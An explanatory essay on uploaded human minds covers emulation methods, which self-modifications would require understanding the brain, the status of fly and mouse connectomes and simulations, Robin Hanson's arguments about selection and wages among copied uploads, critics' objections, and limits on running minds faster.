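# How uploaded minds could modify themselves, and which changes selection would favour

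## What an uploaded mind is and what could be changed in it

An upload, also called a whole brain emulation or em, is a human mind that runs as software. To make one, engineers would record the structure of a particular person's brain in fine detail and build a working model from the record. Nobody has done this. The idea interests economists and philosophers because, as with other software, someone, perhaps the upload itself, could copy it, save it, speed it up, move it to another machine or edit it. Some of these changes would make an upload richer or more numerous than its rivals, so competition would favour uploads with those changes. Which changes are possible depends largely on how the upload was made, especially on how little its makers had to understand about the brain.

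### Copying a mind without explaining it

*If Uploads Come First* (1994), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a way to upload a brain by modelling its small units. These might be synapses (the contacts through which one nerve cell acts on another), whole cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has a limited internal state and a limited number of ways to interact with its neighbours. For each type of unit, researchers would need a rule that gives its next state from its present state and the signals reaching it. They would then take a brain apart and list every unit, its state and its connections. A computer that holds this list and applies the rules repeatedly should respond to a given input much as the brain would have. Hanson expected workable rules to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances,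 so the rules need only be "good enough".

There are several ways to get the list. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a destructive method in which technicians freeze the brain, section it and record the neurons and connections layer by layer. Many people expect this method to come first. In gradual uploading, tiny machines would attach themselves to neurons one at a time, learn to reproduce each cell's behaviour and then replace it. A nondestructive scan would leave the living brain intact beside its copy, but Chalmers saw no imaging technology likely to do it soon.

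Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting software, which means moving it to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as she understands the language it is written in. In a brain, the language corresponds to the behaviour of the small units, and the program to everything those units add up to, such as a person's memories, temper and skills. The people doing the port may understand none of the program. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the field's 2008 roadmap with Nick Bostrom, makes the same assumption. In a passage that Mandelbaum (2022) quotes in *Everything and More*, Sandberg holds that emulation requires understanding the component parts and how they interact, but not a total understanding of the brain.

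The port still has to be accurate. Hanson expects that most "proto-uploads", which get some important detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, would go mad or attempt suicide. He expects much the same of an accurate upload with no connection to the world, though he thinks very crude fingers, eyes or ears might be enough for one that writes novels or does mathematics.

An upload also differs from a convincing imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore reserve the word "emulation"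 for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. This matters for self-modification because an editor can alter a person's memory or mood only if something in the model plays the same causal role as that memory or mood.

### Which changes need an understanding of the brain

Someone who has ported a program without understanding it can control how it runs and what input it receives, but can change very little inside it. An upload's operator is in the same position. The operator can speed up the mind by applying the simulation's rules faster. If the hardware has extra wiring to read out the brain's current state and write it in elsewhere, as Hanson supposes, the operator can also keep a snapshot (a saved state from which identical copies can start later) or start a second copy at once. By controlling the input to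 the simulated eyes and ears, the operator can put the upload in an office or on a beach. None of this requires knowing where in the network a memory is stored.

A drug-like edit would alter one number in the rule for one kind of unit, such as the strength of its response to dopamine, much as a psychoactive drug changes many units of one kind at once. The editor has to know roughly what the number does to a mind. Psychiatrists have a rough idea of what many drugs do, without having a theory of mood. For surgery-like edits, which remove, enlarge or replace a part, the editor has to know where the part ends and what it exchanges with the other parts. In both cases, trial and error can substitute for some of this knowledge, especially if the edits are tested on a copy.

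The level of detail in an upload limits which drug-like edits are possible, because the model must contain whatever is to be adjusted. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy, the source of nearly all existing wiring maps, captures very little about which transmitters and receptors a synapse uses. If an upload's makers had managed without that information, the upload would have no dopamine setting to adjust.

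Rewriting a goal is harder still. The editor would have to find which of billions of connections make a person want to finish her novel, and change them without damaging the beliefs and habits tied to that goal. A port doesn't come with an index showing where each goal is stored. Merging two minds looks even harder, because the editor must also work out which parts of one brain correspond to which parts of the other. This might be manageable for flies, because, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), their brains are highly stereotyped, with similar wiring in each animal, whereas learning drives much of the function of the mammalian cortex. Two people who have learned different things will have stored them differently, so one person's memories would need translating before they could work in the other's network.

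The table sets out the five kinds of change on this basis. The ratings are rough, and two rows cover easy and hard versions of the same change.

| Kind of change | What it alters | Understanding of the brain it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The speed at which the mind runs, the number of copies, the saved snapshots | Little: the port already provides it |
| Mental parts | Particular faculties, by removing, enlarging or replacing a region, or by joining two minds | Some for surgery-like edits, a great deal for merging |
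| Goals | What the upload wants and how it ranks outcomes | A great deal |
| Feelings | Mood, pleasure and pain | Some for a crude, drug-like shift, more for a lasting and selective one |
| Surroundings | The body and world that the upload perceives | Little: the operator changes the inputs and leaves the brain model alone |

Hanson similarly argued that if knowledge of the brain stays limited, people will keep adding equipment on the outside but remain "basically the same sort of people" on the inside, with the same motivations and abilities. He added that evolution has also built brains by wrapping old systems in new modules. The first uploads would be limited by the same ignorance, which suggests that they would change their hardware and surroundings before their goals. That order could shift if running uploads taught neuroscientists how brains work. It very likely would teach them something,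 since they could inspect every simulated cell, which nobody can do with the cells of a living brain.

### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody has uploaded a human or even a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and running a model, and they find that the field falls short on all three. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The most neurons recorded in a mouse is about a million, roughly 1 per cent of its brain.

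Mapping has gone further, at least for insects. In 2024 a large consortium published a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, for the brain of an adult female fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Two more connectomes followed in 2026, and both include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first in *Nature* in June. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the team found that local circuits near the moving parts often control a behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain. An emulator who copied only the brain would miss those circuits. The second connectome, of a male fly, came in September. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, one of whose groups took part in the mapping, announced it in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous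 system* (2026). Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives the count as more than 166,000 neurons.

The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it holds around 120,000 neurons and 523 million software-detected synapses, and that human proofreaders are still working through a small fraction of the cells. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which proofreaders have finished 104. A scan of a whole human brain at similar resolution would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

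Running a very large model is easier by comparison. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the report's co-authors, explains why this was not an upload. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), concludes that the main barrier is the shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware or algorithms.

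The most advanced attempt to put a mapped brain to work is a simulated fruit fly that the start-up Eon Systems showed in March 2026. Its core is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 from the female connectome. (Shiu works on Eon's fly and also co-wrote the 2025 report.) Each simulated neuron adds up incoming current, leaks some of it away and fires when the total passes a threshold. As Mineault explains, the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* has the strength

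*w<sub>ij</sub>* = *g* × *A<sub>ij</sub>*

where *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if they inhibit, and *g* is a single constant for the entire brain, which the modellers fitted by trial and error. Every neuron has the same threshold and the same time constant. Crude as this is, when the modellers switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The team checked the model's predictions by activating the corresponding neurons in living flies. Some held and some failed, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука relates in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026).

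Eon connected this brain to a virtual body with 87 joints. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a few output neurons steer the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and eats.

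Троицкий вариант — Наука reports that Eon posted about the work under the headline "We uploaded a fruit fly", but the company's own technical account is more modest. The leg movements come from controllers that engineers trained to imitate walking flies. The brain model only adjusts those controllers, through a handful of output neurons where a real fly has more than a thousand, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly each one acts on the body. Visual signals enter the brain model but have little effect on behaviour, and Eon calls them somewhat "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The company also warns against reading the result as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full behaviour. The demonstration does show that a bare wiring diagram with uniform neurons carries enough information to link a few sensations to the right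 responses. It offers no evidence about editing feelings or goals, because the model largely lacks the internal states that such edits would change. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" in September, after the male connectome had set off a wave of amateur demonstrations.

Forecasts for human emulations are correspondingly long. The 2025 summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and Asimov Press' essayist thinks a human emulation is likely in the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away, but one of the institute's scientists worked on the same report, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

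### Two assumptions about uploads

Any discussion of modified uploads has to assume that an upload behaves like its original, and most also allow that it may be conscious. Hanson argues that good enough models of the brain's units should produce the same general behaviour in the whole. Mandelbaum objects that nobody knows which properties of the brain matter. If a wiring diagram is enough, emulation is a hard engineering task, but if neurochemical detail matters too, it is much less clear how to proceed. He finds it plausible that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief, but doubts that the same holds for experiences or for motivation, which an upload would be editing when it changed its goals. On consciousness, Chalmers asks what would happen if surgeons replaced a brain neuron by neuron with perfect functional duplicates. The person's behaviour would never change, but their consciousness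 would have to vanish when one tiny component was replaced, fade while they sincerely insisted that nothing was different, or stay. Chalmers finds the first two hard to believe and concludes that a full upload would be conscious. Biological theorists of consciousness reject this conclusion because they hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, however well it is organised, and Chalmers concedes that his argument leaves their view logically possible. Hanson sidesteps the dispute by arguing that an upload must act as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. Knowing how uploads behave is nearly enough to predict which ones will prosper, because employers and lenders respond to what an upload does, but whether that prosperity is good for anyone depends on who is right about consciousness.

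## How selection would work among uploads

A copy of an upload could start work the day it was switched on, with all the original's training, whereas a child needs about two decades of support before it can earn a living. Making a copy would therefore be partly an investment. In 1994 Hanson concluded that if people could make copies freely, a few uploads willing to copy themselves for low pay would set the wage for everyone in their trade's labour market, and human values would begin to evolve again, this time quickly.

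### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep whatever she cannot share, such as her job, her spouse or a painting, so the copy would start without them. Hanson supposes that she might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which requires its wages, plus the interest on any savings it receives, to cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are high enough, the copy could even borrow the price of its own computer and body, repay the loan from its earnings and still be glad to exist. A lawyer who does have feelings about copies would raise her minimum if she dislikes the competition, or lower it if she likes the company.

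Each lawyer therefore has a lowest wage at which she will allow a copy:

lowest acceptable wage = hardware rent + loan repayment + what the copy wants for itself

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year (all figures here are invented). Hardware rental, energy and upkeep for one upload cost $10,000 a year. Each new copy also borrows $40,000 to set up in practice and repays $5,000 a year for ten years. Three uploaded lawyers are equally good at the job and differ only in how much money they want left over after these costs.

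| Lawyer | Hardware rent | Loan repayment | Wanted for itself | Lowest acceptable wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $10,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Beth | $10,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Cora | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |

At a wage of $100,000, all three agree to be copied. The new lawyers can find clients only by charging less, so the wage falls. Ada stops copying at $75,000 and Beth at $35,000, but Cora continues until the wage reaches $20,000. At that wage, one of Ada's indebted copies would have $5,000 left after rent and repayments, a twelfth of what Ada thought a copy needed. Many of the earlier lawyers leave the trade, but there are more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them are copies of Cora.

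Ada gains nothing by refusing to copy herself, because Cora's copies will undercut her anyway. The three could keep the wage up if they all agreed to limit their copies, so Hanson has to assume that too many uploads are willing to copy themselves for such an agreement to hold. He also expects some families of copies to decide centrally how many to make, so that they can charge more than a copy costs to run and recover what they spent on training. Software companies price their products the same way. Such a family could hold the wage up only until a rival family trained for the same work.

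Uploads would take over some trades more slowly than others. A thousand copies of one person would think alike, which is a handicap in creative work, though it may help a law firm that wants a reputation for consistent service. Janitors would be harder to replace than programmers while uploads lacked good bodies. If no upload had trained for a trade, investors could lend a few uploads the money to learn it. These obstacles would mostly affect how fast the wage falls.

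The wage could fall no lower than subsistence, the income that just pays for an upload's hardware, energy and upkeep, which is $10,000 in the example. It could stop falling at a higher level if no capable upload thought copies worth making for so little. Hanson accepts that this would happen if people kept their present values, since few people who would be productive as uploads would work for bare subsistence today. His argument that wages would fall to subsistence therefore depends on values changing.

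### Why present values might not last

People who wanted as many descendants as possible could donate to sperm or egg banks as often as the banks allowed, but hardly anybody does. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) uses this to argue that human nature is in "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that our inherited desires no longer maximise our offspring in the conditions we live in. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed as they are, he would expect preferences to adapt. People might evolve a direct wish for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control, or a culture that favours large families might spread sooner than any gene. Both he and Hanson mention the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who have averaged about nine children per family.

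Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for two centuries, although Malthus predicted that population growth would keep workers poor. Bostrom argues that two things have held population growth back. People don't especially want the largest possible families, and human biology is slow, since a couple can have only about one child a year and that child can't reproduce for some fifteen years. Uploading would remove the biological limit at once, because a copy needs no time to mature, and the number of uploads might double in days. No economy could keep up for long. Even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of the time elapsed, whereas unrestrained copying multiplies the population by the same factor in every period. The last two hundred years are therefore poor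 evidence about uploads. People's limited interest in reproducing would still hold population growth back unless selection removed it.

Selection requires that individuals vary, that their offspring inherit the variations, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Human values meet the last two conditions poorly. A child receives half of each parent's genes and picks up many of its values from friends, teachers and strangers, and even a strong wish for children raises a family's numbers slowly. A copied upload starts with every value its original had, so Hanson expects outside ideas to have less chance to interfere with inheritance. Some uploads can also leave vastly more copies than others, because a lineage (an upload together with all copies descended from it) can grow as fast as factories build computers and lenders finance them.

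Variation is a harder condition for uploads to meet, because exact copying produces no mutations. Bostrom points out that uploads could check each copy against the original before running it. New differences would have to come from later experience or from editing. Hanson expects some to appear among copies of the same person, since someone with a million copies would try hard to be different from them, much as identical twins raised together differ more than twins raised apart. But he expects most variation to come from differences between the people who upload. Cora, for example, was content with $5,000 before anyone copied her. Bostrom also assumes that people already differ in relevant ways, saying that some people alive today would surely copy themselves many times and give up leisure if doing so increased their fitness. An upload's fitness is the long-run rate at which its lineage gains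 copies or the wealth to buy them.

At first, selection among uploads would work like a very strict hiring process, and nobody would need to know how to edit a goal. The values of the few original uploads willing to work for the lowest pay would soon dominate. After that, Hanson says, values could change only as fast as people's values drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances.

Investors could speed this up. A lender who understood the process would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, because they would be the most likely to repay. Experimenters could go further by starting many copies from one snapshot, giving each the equivalent of a different drug, or even torturing some, and keeping whichever turned out most useful. Psychologists cannot restart a living person from the same point in this way. Hanson does not recommend such experiments and suspects that ordinary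 human variety would make them unnecessary, but he expects that somebody would do them if they worked. He also says that the upload era would end, and many of his conclusions might no longer apply, once people understood brains well enough to modify them substantially, by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds, or had human-level artificial intelligence at a competitive price.

### What selection would favour

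Hanson expects selection among uploads to favour values that give a lineage the highest long-term financial return on everything it spends, whether on new copies, training or rest. He thinks uploads with the strongest urge to copy themselves would do well only for a time, because a lineage that makes copies for the pleasure of having them will eventually pay for some that earn less than they cost. Uploads who are too reluctant to copy themselves would also lose out, because they would pass up profitable investments.

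Hanson therefore does not expect uploads to become as poor as they could. Selection would preserve an afternoon off if it improved the following week's work enough, but would remove what he calls "frills", consumption that adds too little to long-term productivity to justify its cost. He lists leisure among the possible investments but does not estimate how much would be worthwhile, so his argument is consistent with either a fairly pleasant working life or a grim one.

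Copying could also let an employer have rested, cheerful workers while paying for almost no rest. In a 2016 review of Hanson's later book on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes an upload that takes a holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every worker remembers a life of constant holidays, yet at any moment about 99.9 per cent of the employer's uploads are working.

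Hanson expects selection to favour uploads that do not regard the deletions in this scheme as deaths. Suppose a lineage can spend $1,000 on a copy that has a one in ten chance of winning a $15,000 contract. If the copy fails, it runs out of money and its landlord evicts it from its hardware. A lineage that makes a hundred such attempts spends $100,000, can expect to earn about $150,000, and loses about ninety copies. Many people would refuse because they would count each eviction as a death. Others might compare it to drinking too much at a party and forgetting the evening, since they would lose only the experience since the last copy was made. A group of related uploads that all took this second view would come close to what Carl Shulman later called a superorganism.

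Indifference to losing a copy is compatible with great caution about losing the lineage. If a lineage reinvests everything, its wealth after *n* periods is

*W<sub>n</sub>* = *W*<sub>0</sub> × *R*<sub>1</sub> × *R*<sub>2</sub> × … × *R<sub>n</sub>*

where *W*<sub>0</sub> is its starting wealth and each *R* is the factor by which its wealth grows or shrinks in one period. A single zero wipes out the product. Take a bet that either triples the lineage's wealth or destroys it, with equal chances. On average it multiplies wealth by 1.5, but a lineage that stakes everything on it each time has one chance in 32 of surviving five rounds. Hanson says in a footnote that evolved values should be roughly neutral about risk over the long term, which seems to him to imply valuing the returns of short, independent periods roughly by their logarithm. Under that rule a total loss counts as infinitely bad,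 while the loss of one copy among thousands barely registers.

Hanson thinks the desire for children may be the hardest value to change. Early technology probably could not create a baby's brain or model its development, and even later a child would be a poor investment compared with an adult copy that can work immediately. Other adults can also provide the new ways of seeing things that children bring, at much lower cost.

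### What *The Age of Em* changed

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, again predicts that wages would fall, and estimates how far. Once engineers have scanned 1,000 people to compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful small "tweaks" to their minds, he expects almost all wages to come within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Cora's $20,000, twice her rent, would fall within that range. Lives could differ greatly within it, and a reviewer complained of this vagueness in Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), asking whether wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. Hanson also expects more winners than he did in 1994, when he thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if scanning stayed expensive or hardware became very cheap. In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive lineages, which he calls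 clans.

The book puts more weight on ability and good character in explaining who wins. Its uploads are about as exceptional as Olympic medallists or heads of state. They work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience, and they tend to be agreeable, conscientious and married, because Hanson believes that such people are more productive. His colleague Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), argued that the book is inconsistent, because it often infers what uploads would do from what people typically do, yet holds that only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people would be copied. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. The objection has some force, because Hanson's own 1994 argument favours people with extreme values. Hanson's best defence is that friendship and marriage may make workers more productive,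 but the evidence for that comes from people who need sleep, grow old and cannot be restarted from a snapshot, so it may not apply to uploads.

In a passage that Caplan quotes elsewhere on Econlib, Hanson argues that even the most skilled upload could be as plentiful as any other, so most of the extra pay that clever or healthy workers now receive would disappear. Employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since lawyers would no longer cost much more. A gifted upload would get more copies of herself, each paid about the same as everyone else. Hanson states the assumptions, also present in the contract lawyer's case, that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

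The book's *Introduction* describes "spurs", copies that an upload makes for a task lasting several hours. A spur then ends, or retires to a far slower speed that costs very little to run. Most uploads at any one time are spurs, and Hanson expects them to treat ending as a question of what they want to remember, as in the party comparison. Slate Star Codex observes that it hardly matters whether they are right, because the uploads who think this way will be the ones who volunteer.

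Hanson assumes in the book that only small tweaks to minds are possible, so he thinks uploads are more likely to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting than to lose a major human capacity altogether. In his version of Bostrom's disequilibrium, the industrial age is a "dreamtime" in which wealth protects people from the consequences of badly adapted behaviour, and low birth rates are the clearest sign of it.

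### Objections and Hanson's replies

In his book *Citizen Cyborg*, the bioethicist James Hughes called the future described in the 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". He and Hanson argued about it by e-mail in 2006, and a journal printed the exchange as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes asked how Hanson's forecast differed from social Darwinism, since the uploads who might want unions or a minimum wage would be eliminated. Hanson answered that he was predicting this outcome, not recommending it. He said economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case, because it is the easiest to analyse, and add regulations afterwards.

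Hughes also doubted the prediction itself. Societies already restrain competition between workers, and he saw no reason for them to stop. They could forbid anyone to work more than fifty hours a week, ban drugs that make employees loyal, and require uploads to spend at least 30 per cent of their processing time on unpaid activities of their own. They could also limit copying. Hanson replied that any law that raised wages far above the cost of hardware would prevent most uploads from existing, and that people would be very tempted to break it. He imagined an upload called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers. The hardware to run each worker costs $1 a year, but the legal wage is $100. Obeying the law costs Smith $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, who will not report him, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers.

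To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer able to run an upload efficiently, and no country could be allowed to offer a refuge from the wage law. Hanson and Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. Hughes thought cheaper surveillance could make enforcement affordable, while Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Neither offered evidence about the cost of enforcement, which largely determines whether a wage law is feasible. But Hanson's example does show that a wage law becomes harder to enforce as it becomes more generous.

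This dispute rested on a moral disagreement. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so limiting copies wrongs nobody. Hanson thinks creating a life worth living is good, so preventing billions of them is a serious loss, though not necessarily a decisive one. The same difference made redistribution difficult to discuss, because Cora's copies are individually the poorest people in the market but collectively the most successful lineage. Hughes wanted money to go from rich to poor whether one counted individuals or lineages. Hanson, who prefers taxing copies to banning them, would not endorse a transfer until Hughes had said which group was poor.

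Two commentators objected. The novelist David Brin compared Hanson's world to the early seas, where simple creatures produced as many offspring as they could. He predicted that some uploads would find ways to prey on others, and suggested that a more complex and dangerous environment might reward parents who invest heavily in a few offspring. Hanson's essay had already allowed for one kind of predator, pirates who steal a copy of someone and force millions of duplicates to work as slaves. It answers Brin's second point less fully, because its case against raising children assumes that trained adults can cope with any new conditions. The other commentator, Giulio Prisco, expected people to merge with one another and to copy and paste memories and mental parts, so that a separate class of uploads would never last. On Hanson's account, that would end the upload era.

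In an online discussion with Hanson, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong worried that if uploads make copies whenever it is profitable and delete them when it no longer is, the world will fill with short lives over which the people living them have little control. Many would die in a recession, since an upload that cannot pay its rent stops running. Armstrong said he would gladly accept a future with no mathematicians and no copy of himself to avoid this one. Hanson asked whether he also thought that most animals and most people in history, who also lived near subsistence, would have been better off never existing. Armstrong answered that he would rather their lives had been better than more numerous.

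Hanson also argued that frequent deletion need not cause much terror, because fear of death depends on psychology and on how people think about what is happening to them. Selection partly supports this, since a terrified worker is probably a bad one. But it also weakens his claim in the 1994 essay that highly copied uploads are no worse off from their own point of view, because they chose to have many poor copies over one rich one. If lenders finance only people who will agree to this, their agreement is weak evidence that the copies have good lives.

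## A mind run on more hardware

In the lawyers' example, $10,000 a year rents enough hardware to run one upload at human speed. A lineage with another $10,000 to spend could run a second copy, run the first upload at double speed, or give her more processors and memory in the hope that she can think about more things at once. Of these options, only the last would require much understanding of the brain.

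### What speed is worth and what it costs

An upload at double speed experiences two seconds for each second that passes. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that even a 10 per cent advantage gives the faster mind more than an extra month every year. He concludes that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. But the faster upload pays more to rent hardware, and a rival could spend the same extra money on a copy that works one day in ten. The rival and its copy would then work as many hours in total as the faster upload. Speed beats copying when one mind has to do all the work, or when the work is urgent. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because a fast worker can coordinate more tasks. A very fast programmer might spend a subjective lifetime on one software system.

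The book also claims that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. This is because a brain consists of billions of slow parts working simultaneously. If one processor updates a thousand neurons in turn, a second processor can take over half of them, so each round takes half the time and the upload runs twice as fast for twice the hardware cost.

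In the chapter *Scales*, Hanson calls the highest speed at which this still works the "top cheap" speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, it would still finish about a million times sooner than the neuron. The 10,000 is illustrative, and Hanson adds that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling were expensive.

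Slowing down saves money only up to a point. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an upload at half speed needs half the computing power but about the same amount of memory to hold her brain. Hanson used estimates of both to put the slowest worthwhile speed somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex review describes how an upload could retire by slowing down. If a year at human speed costs $100, an upload with $10 in savings could run at a thousandth of that speed for 10 cents a year, and a bond paying 1 per cent would cover the bill indefinitely. Her lineage would persist without growing. She would experience about a week every twenty years, and might die in a war after only a few minutes of her own time.

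### A body for a fast mind

A mind running hundreds of times faster than normal would find a human-sized body very sluggish, so in 1994 Hanson proposed a proportionally smaller one. He assumed that a brain model at normal speed needs 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second and 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory. He also assumed that it could run on the nanomechanical computers, with molecular-scale moving parts, that the engineer Eric Drexler had described. A human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could then hold a brain that runs about 260 times faster than ours and uses about 16 watts. The body would move faster by the same factor, so the brain could keep up with it.

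Such people would glow in air, so they might live under water to keep cool. Gravity would feel weaker to them, and they would see less detail. For comfort, they might plant tiny trees under an artificial sun that rose every five and a half minutes. Hanson thought billions of them could live in a single high-rise, given enough power and cooling. A billion would use 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

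The design depends heavily on the first assumption. Sotala cites a later estimate, from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, that an upload would most likely need between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations per second. Hanson's tiny brain performs about 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> instructions per second. The two units are not strictly comparable, but if they were equal, the brain would run at about a quarter of human speed at the low end of that range and take more than a year to live through one second at the high end.

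Many uploads could do without such a body. They could work in virtual offices, or keep their brains in one place and control machines elsewhere, as long as the connection was cheap and fast enough.

### Why a thousand processors do not make a mind a thousand times faster

Sotala notes that recent gains in computing power have come increasingly from adding processors, not from making each one faster. Amdahl's law gives the benefit:

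speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

where *f* is the share of the work that processors can do in parallel and *n* is the number of processors. Suppose a report takes a lawyer 20 hours. One hour goes on planning, which she has to do in sequence, and 19 hours go on reading, which she can divide up, so *f* is 0.95. With 1,000 processors the reading takes just over a minute, but the planning still takes an hour. The report is finished 19.6 times faster, for a thousand times the hardware. With unlimited processors the speed-up would never exceed 20.

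For an emulated brain *f* should be much closer to 1, which is why Hanson expects cost to stay proportional to speed. But Amdahl's law leaves out the time that processors spend exchanging results. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million synapses, on chips that keep memory beside each processing core. The model ran 22.7 times faster than living tissue on four chips, a record, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight. Updating the neurons took less time than collecting, sending or delivering their signals.

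*Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) reached a similar result with a mathematical model of simulation performance. In large clusters, network delay between machines always became the main bottleneck, and adding more machines could slow the simulation down. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between processors, not processing power, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains. These findings don't rule out a million-fold speed-up on future hardware, but whether cost would rise only in proportion to speed depends on how well engineers can connect processors.

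The measurements also give a rough idea of what running an upload would cost today. Schöfmann and colleagues' four chips used about 12.6 joules for each simulated second. If energy use grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human brain's 86 billion neurons at human speed would take about 14 megawatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $12 million a year. Hanson's 7-millimetre upload would use less than one 200-millionth of that energy for each second of her experience.

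### Wider instead of faster

People with bigger computers often take on bigger problems. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that the parallel part of a problem tends to grow as data is added while the sequential part stays the same. The lawyer with 1,000 processors could still spend 20 hours on her report but do 19,000 hours' worth of reading.

Sotala suggests that extra parallel power might do something similar inside a mind, acting like a larger working memory that lets an upload follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations in a decision. He points out that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. This is weak evidence about uploads, because an animal with a large brain grew up with its extra neurons and wired them in as it learned. An emulation starts as a fixed list of units and connections.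 Once every simulated neuron has the computing power it needs, extra processors go unused, and extra memory isn't connected to the emulation's own memory.

To use extra hardware for a larger mind, someone would have to add neurons and connect them to the rest, which means designing a new mental part. Sotala therefore lists parallel power among the advantages that depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. Until minds are that easy to work with, an upload could use spare capacity for snapshots, ordinary software or more copies of herself.

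### Distance, waiting and old age

The speed of light limits how far apart fast uploads can live. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that uploads running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality within 15 kilometres of each other. A signal takes a tenth of a millisecond to make the round trip, which feels to them like a tenth of a second, about as long as a quick human reaction. The distance shrinks as uploads run faster, and the table extends his figure to other speeds.

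| Speed relative to a human | Clock time for one subjective day | Farthest comfortable meeting | Clock time for 200 subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 15,000 km | 200 years |
| 260 | 5.5 minutes | 58 km | 9 months |
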